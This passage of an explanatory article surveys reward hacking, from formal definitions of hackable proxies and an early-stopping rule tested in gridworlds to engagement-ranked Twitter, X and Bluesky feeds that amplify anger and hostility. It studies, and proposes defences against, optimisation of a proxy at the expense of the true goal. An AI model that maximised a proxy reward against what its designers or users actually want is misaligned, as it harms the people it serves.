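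Skalse and colleagues say this definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only disagreement is about behaviour that no training process would find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead. This would score badly on dishes and very well on what people want, but it is no reason to worry about the dishwashing reward. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. In one set of experiments they cite, researchers built proxies by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings.

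*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Clicks are also hackable by this definition in the example of the 1,000 posts, because showing posts at random is worth 498.5 on average, while always showing the most clicked post is worth −1,000.

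### Stopping early

If a proxy works well under weak optimisation, designers could stop optimising before the proxy leads to worse results. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such a stopping point exists. They generated gridworlds and other small environments, paired true rewards with proxies at various distances, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

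They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction increases both at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face. The proxy still rises, but the true reward may fall.

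Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction)

If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest rate. By then the path has turned more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction. A true reward 30 degrees from the proxy on the other side could therefore be more than 90 degrees from the path, which would mean it is falling.

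The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gives up this reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the limit might fall. It therefore suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. If designers set θ too low, the rule may not protect them.

### A feed ranked by engagement

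Social media feeds are a real-world example of strong optimisation for a simple proxy. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or spend two minutes on it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

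In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. They judged each tweet's emotions and politics, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets partly separated the algorithm's effect from participants' own choices, because the latest tweets came from accounts they had chosen to follow.

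An earlier version of the paper gives the main results for political tweets as percentages.

| Political tweets that expressed | Engagement feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 62% | 52% |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | 46% | 38% |

Tweets from the engagement feed also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Participants said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people said they wanted, except on politics. The audit compared two feeds during one period, so it can't show whether the match got worse as Twitter optimised harder for engagement.

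Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The pool of about twenty tweets may have been too small to include many civil ones from political opponents.

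*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a larger set of values. It studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants rated how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts in their feeds. The values in posts from accounts they followed matched their own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with their own.

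The result was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and shared posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a post could therefore bring more posts like it. This explanation rests on 961 likes, shares and replies from 149 people, and nobody has tested it by changing what people reply to.

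Epstein and colleagues found a negative relation, but *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between ranking posts by engagement and ranking them by the values participants chose for a feed to promote. The two rankings were orthogonal by the definition based on correlation.

An experiment on the social network Bluesky gives stronger evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers built the feeds themselves. Northwestern's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. People on the engagement feed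 came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, but how they posted, liked and shared didn't differ significantly.

It is less clear whether such feeds change people's opinions. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarisation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative.

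### Where the fault lies

The ranking algorithm seems to have done what its owners asked. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with it than with a chronological feed. If angry posts draw replies and replies raise a post's score, angry posts will rise in the feed, so the algorithm didn't need a goal of making anyone angry or a model of what anger is.

That points to the objective, and X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has said much the same. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier called the part of the algorithm that predicts replies the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to enrage them. X then gave this prediction 15 times more weight for posts by friends, and Bier said the change reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but if he is right, changing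 one part of the scoring removed much of the problem.

It is less clear that the owners chose the wrong objective for themselves. As ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, most platforms earn nearly all their money from advertising, so they need people to stay and see ads. Engagement may be a poor proxy for what users value but a good one for revenue. Users would then be like the tenant whose landlord has locked the thermostat at 17 degrees, with a device that works but serves somebody else.

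This conflict may be smaller than it looks. Milli and colleagues cite platforms that kept more of their users after adding survey answers to their rankings, and a study in which moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce likes or shares. In the Bluesky experiment, people whose feed limited the influence of extreme users enjoyed the site more after the election than people with the engagement feed. These results don't show how such changes would affect a large platform's revenue over several years.

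Even with better measures of what users want, someone would still have to decide whose wishes should count. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* compared 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that those dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than those engaging constructively with them. But likes reflect only the preferences of people who click the button, and a broader sample of Americans, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets.

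Asking every user would not fully solve this either, because the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' own answers still included attacks on the other side. They also tried a version that ranked the less hostile tweet higher when a user wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The rule protects the targets of the attacks, whose interests don't appear in the users' answers.
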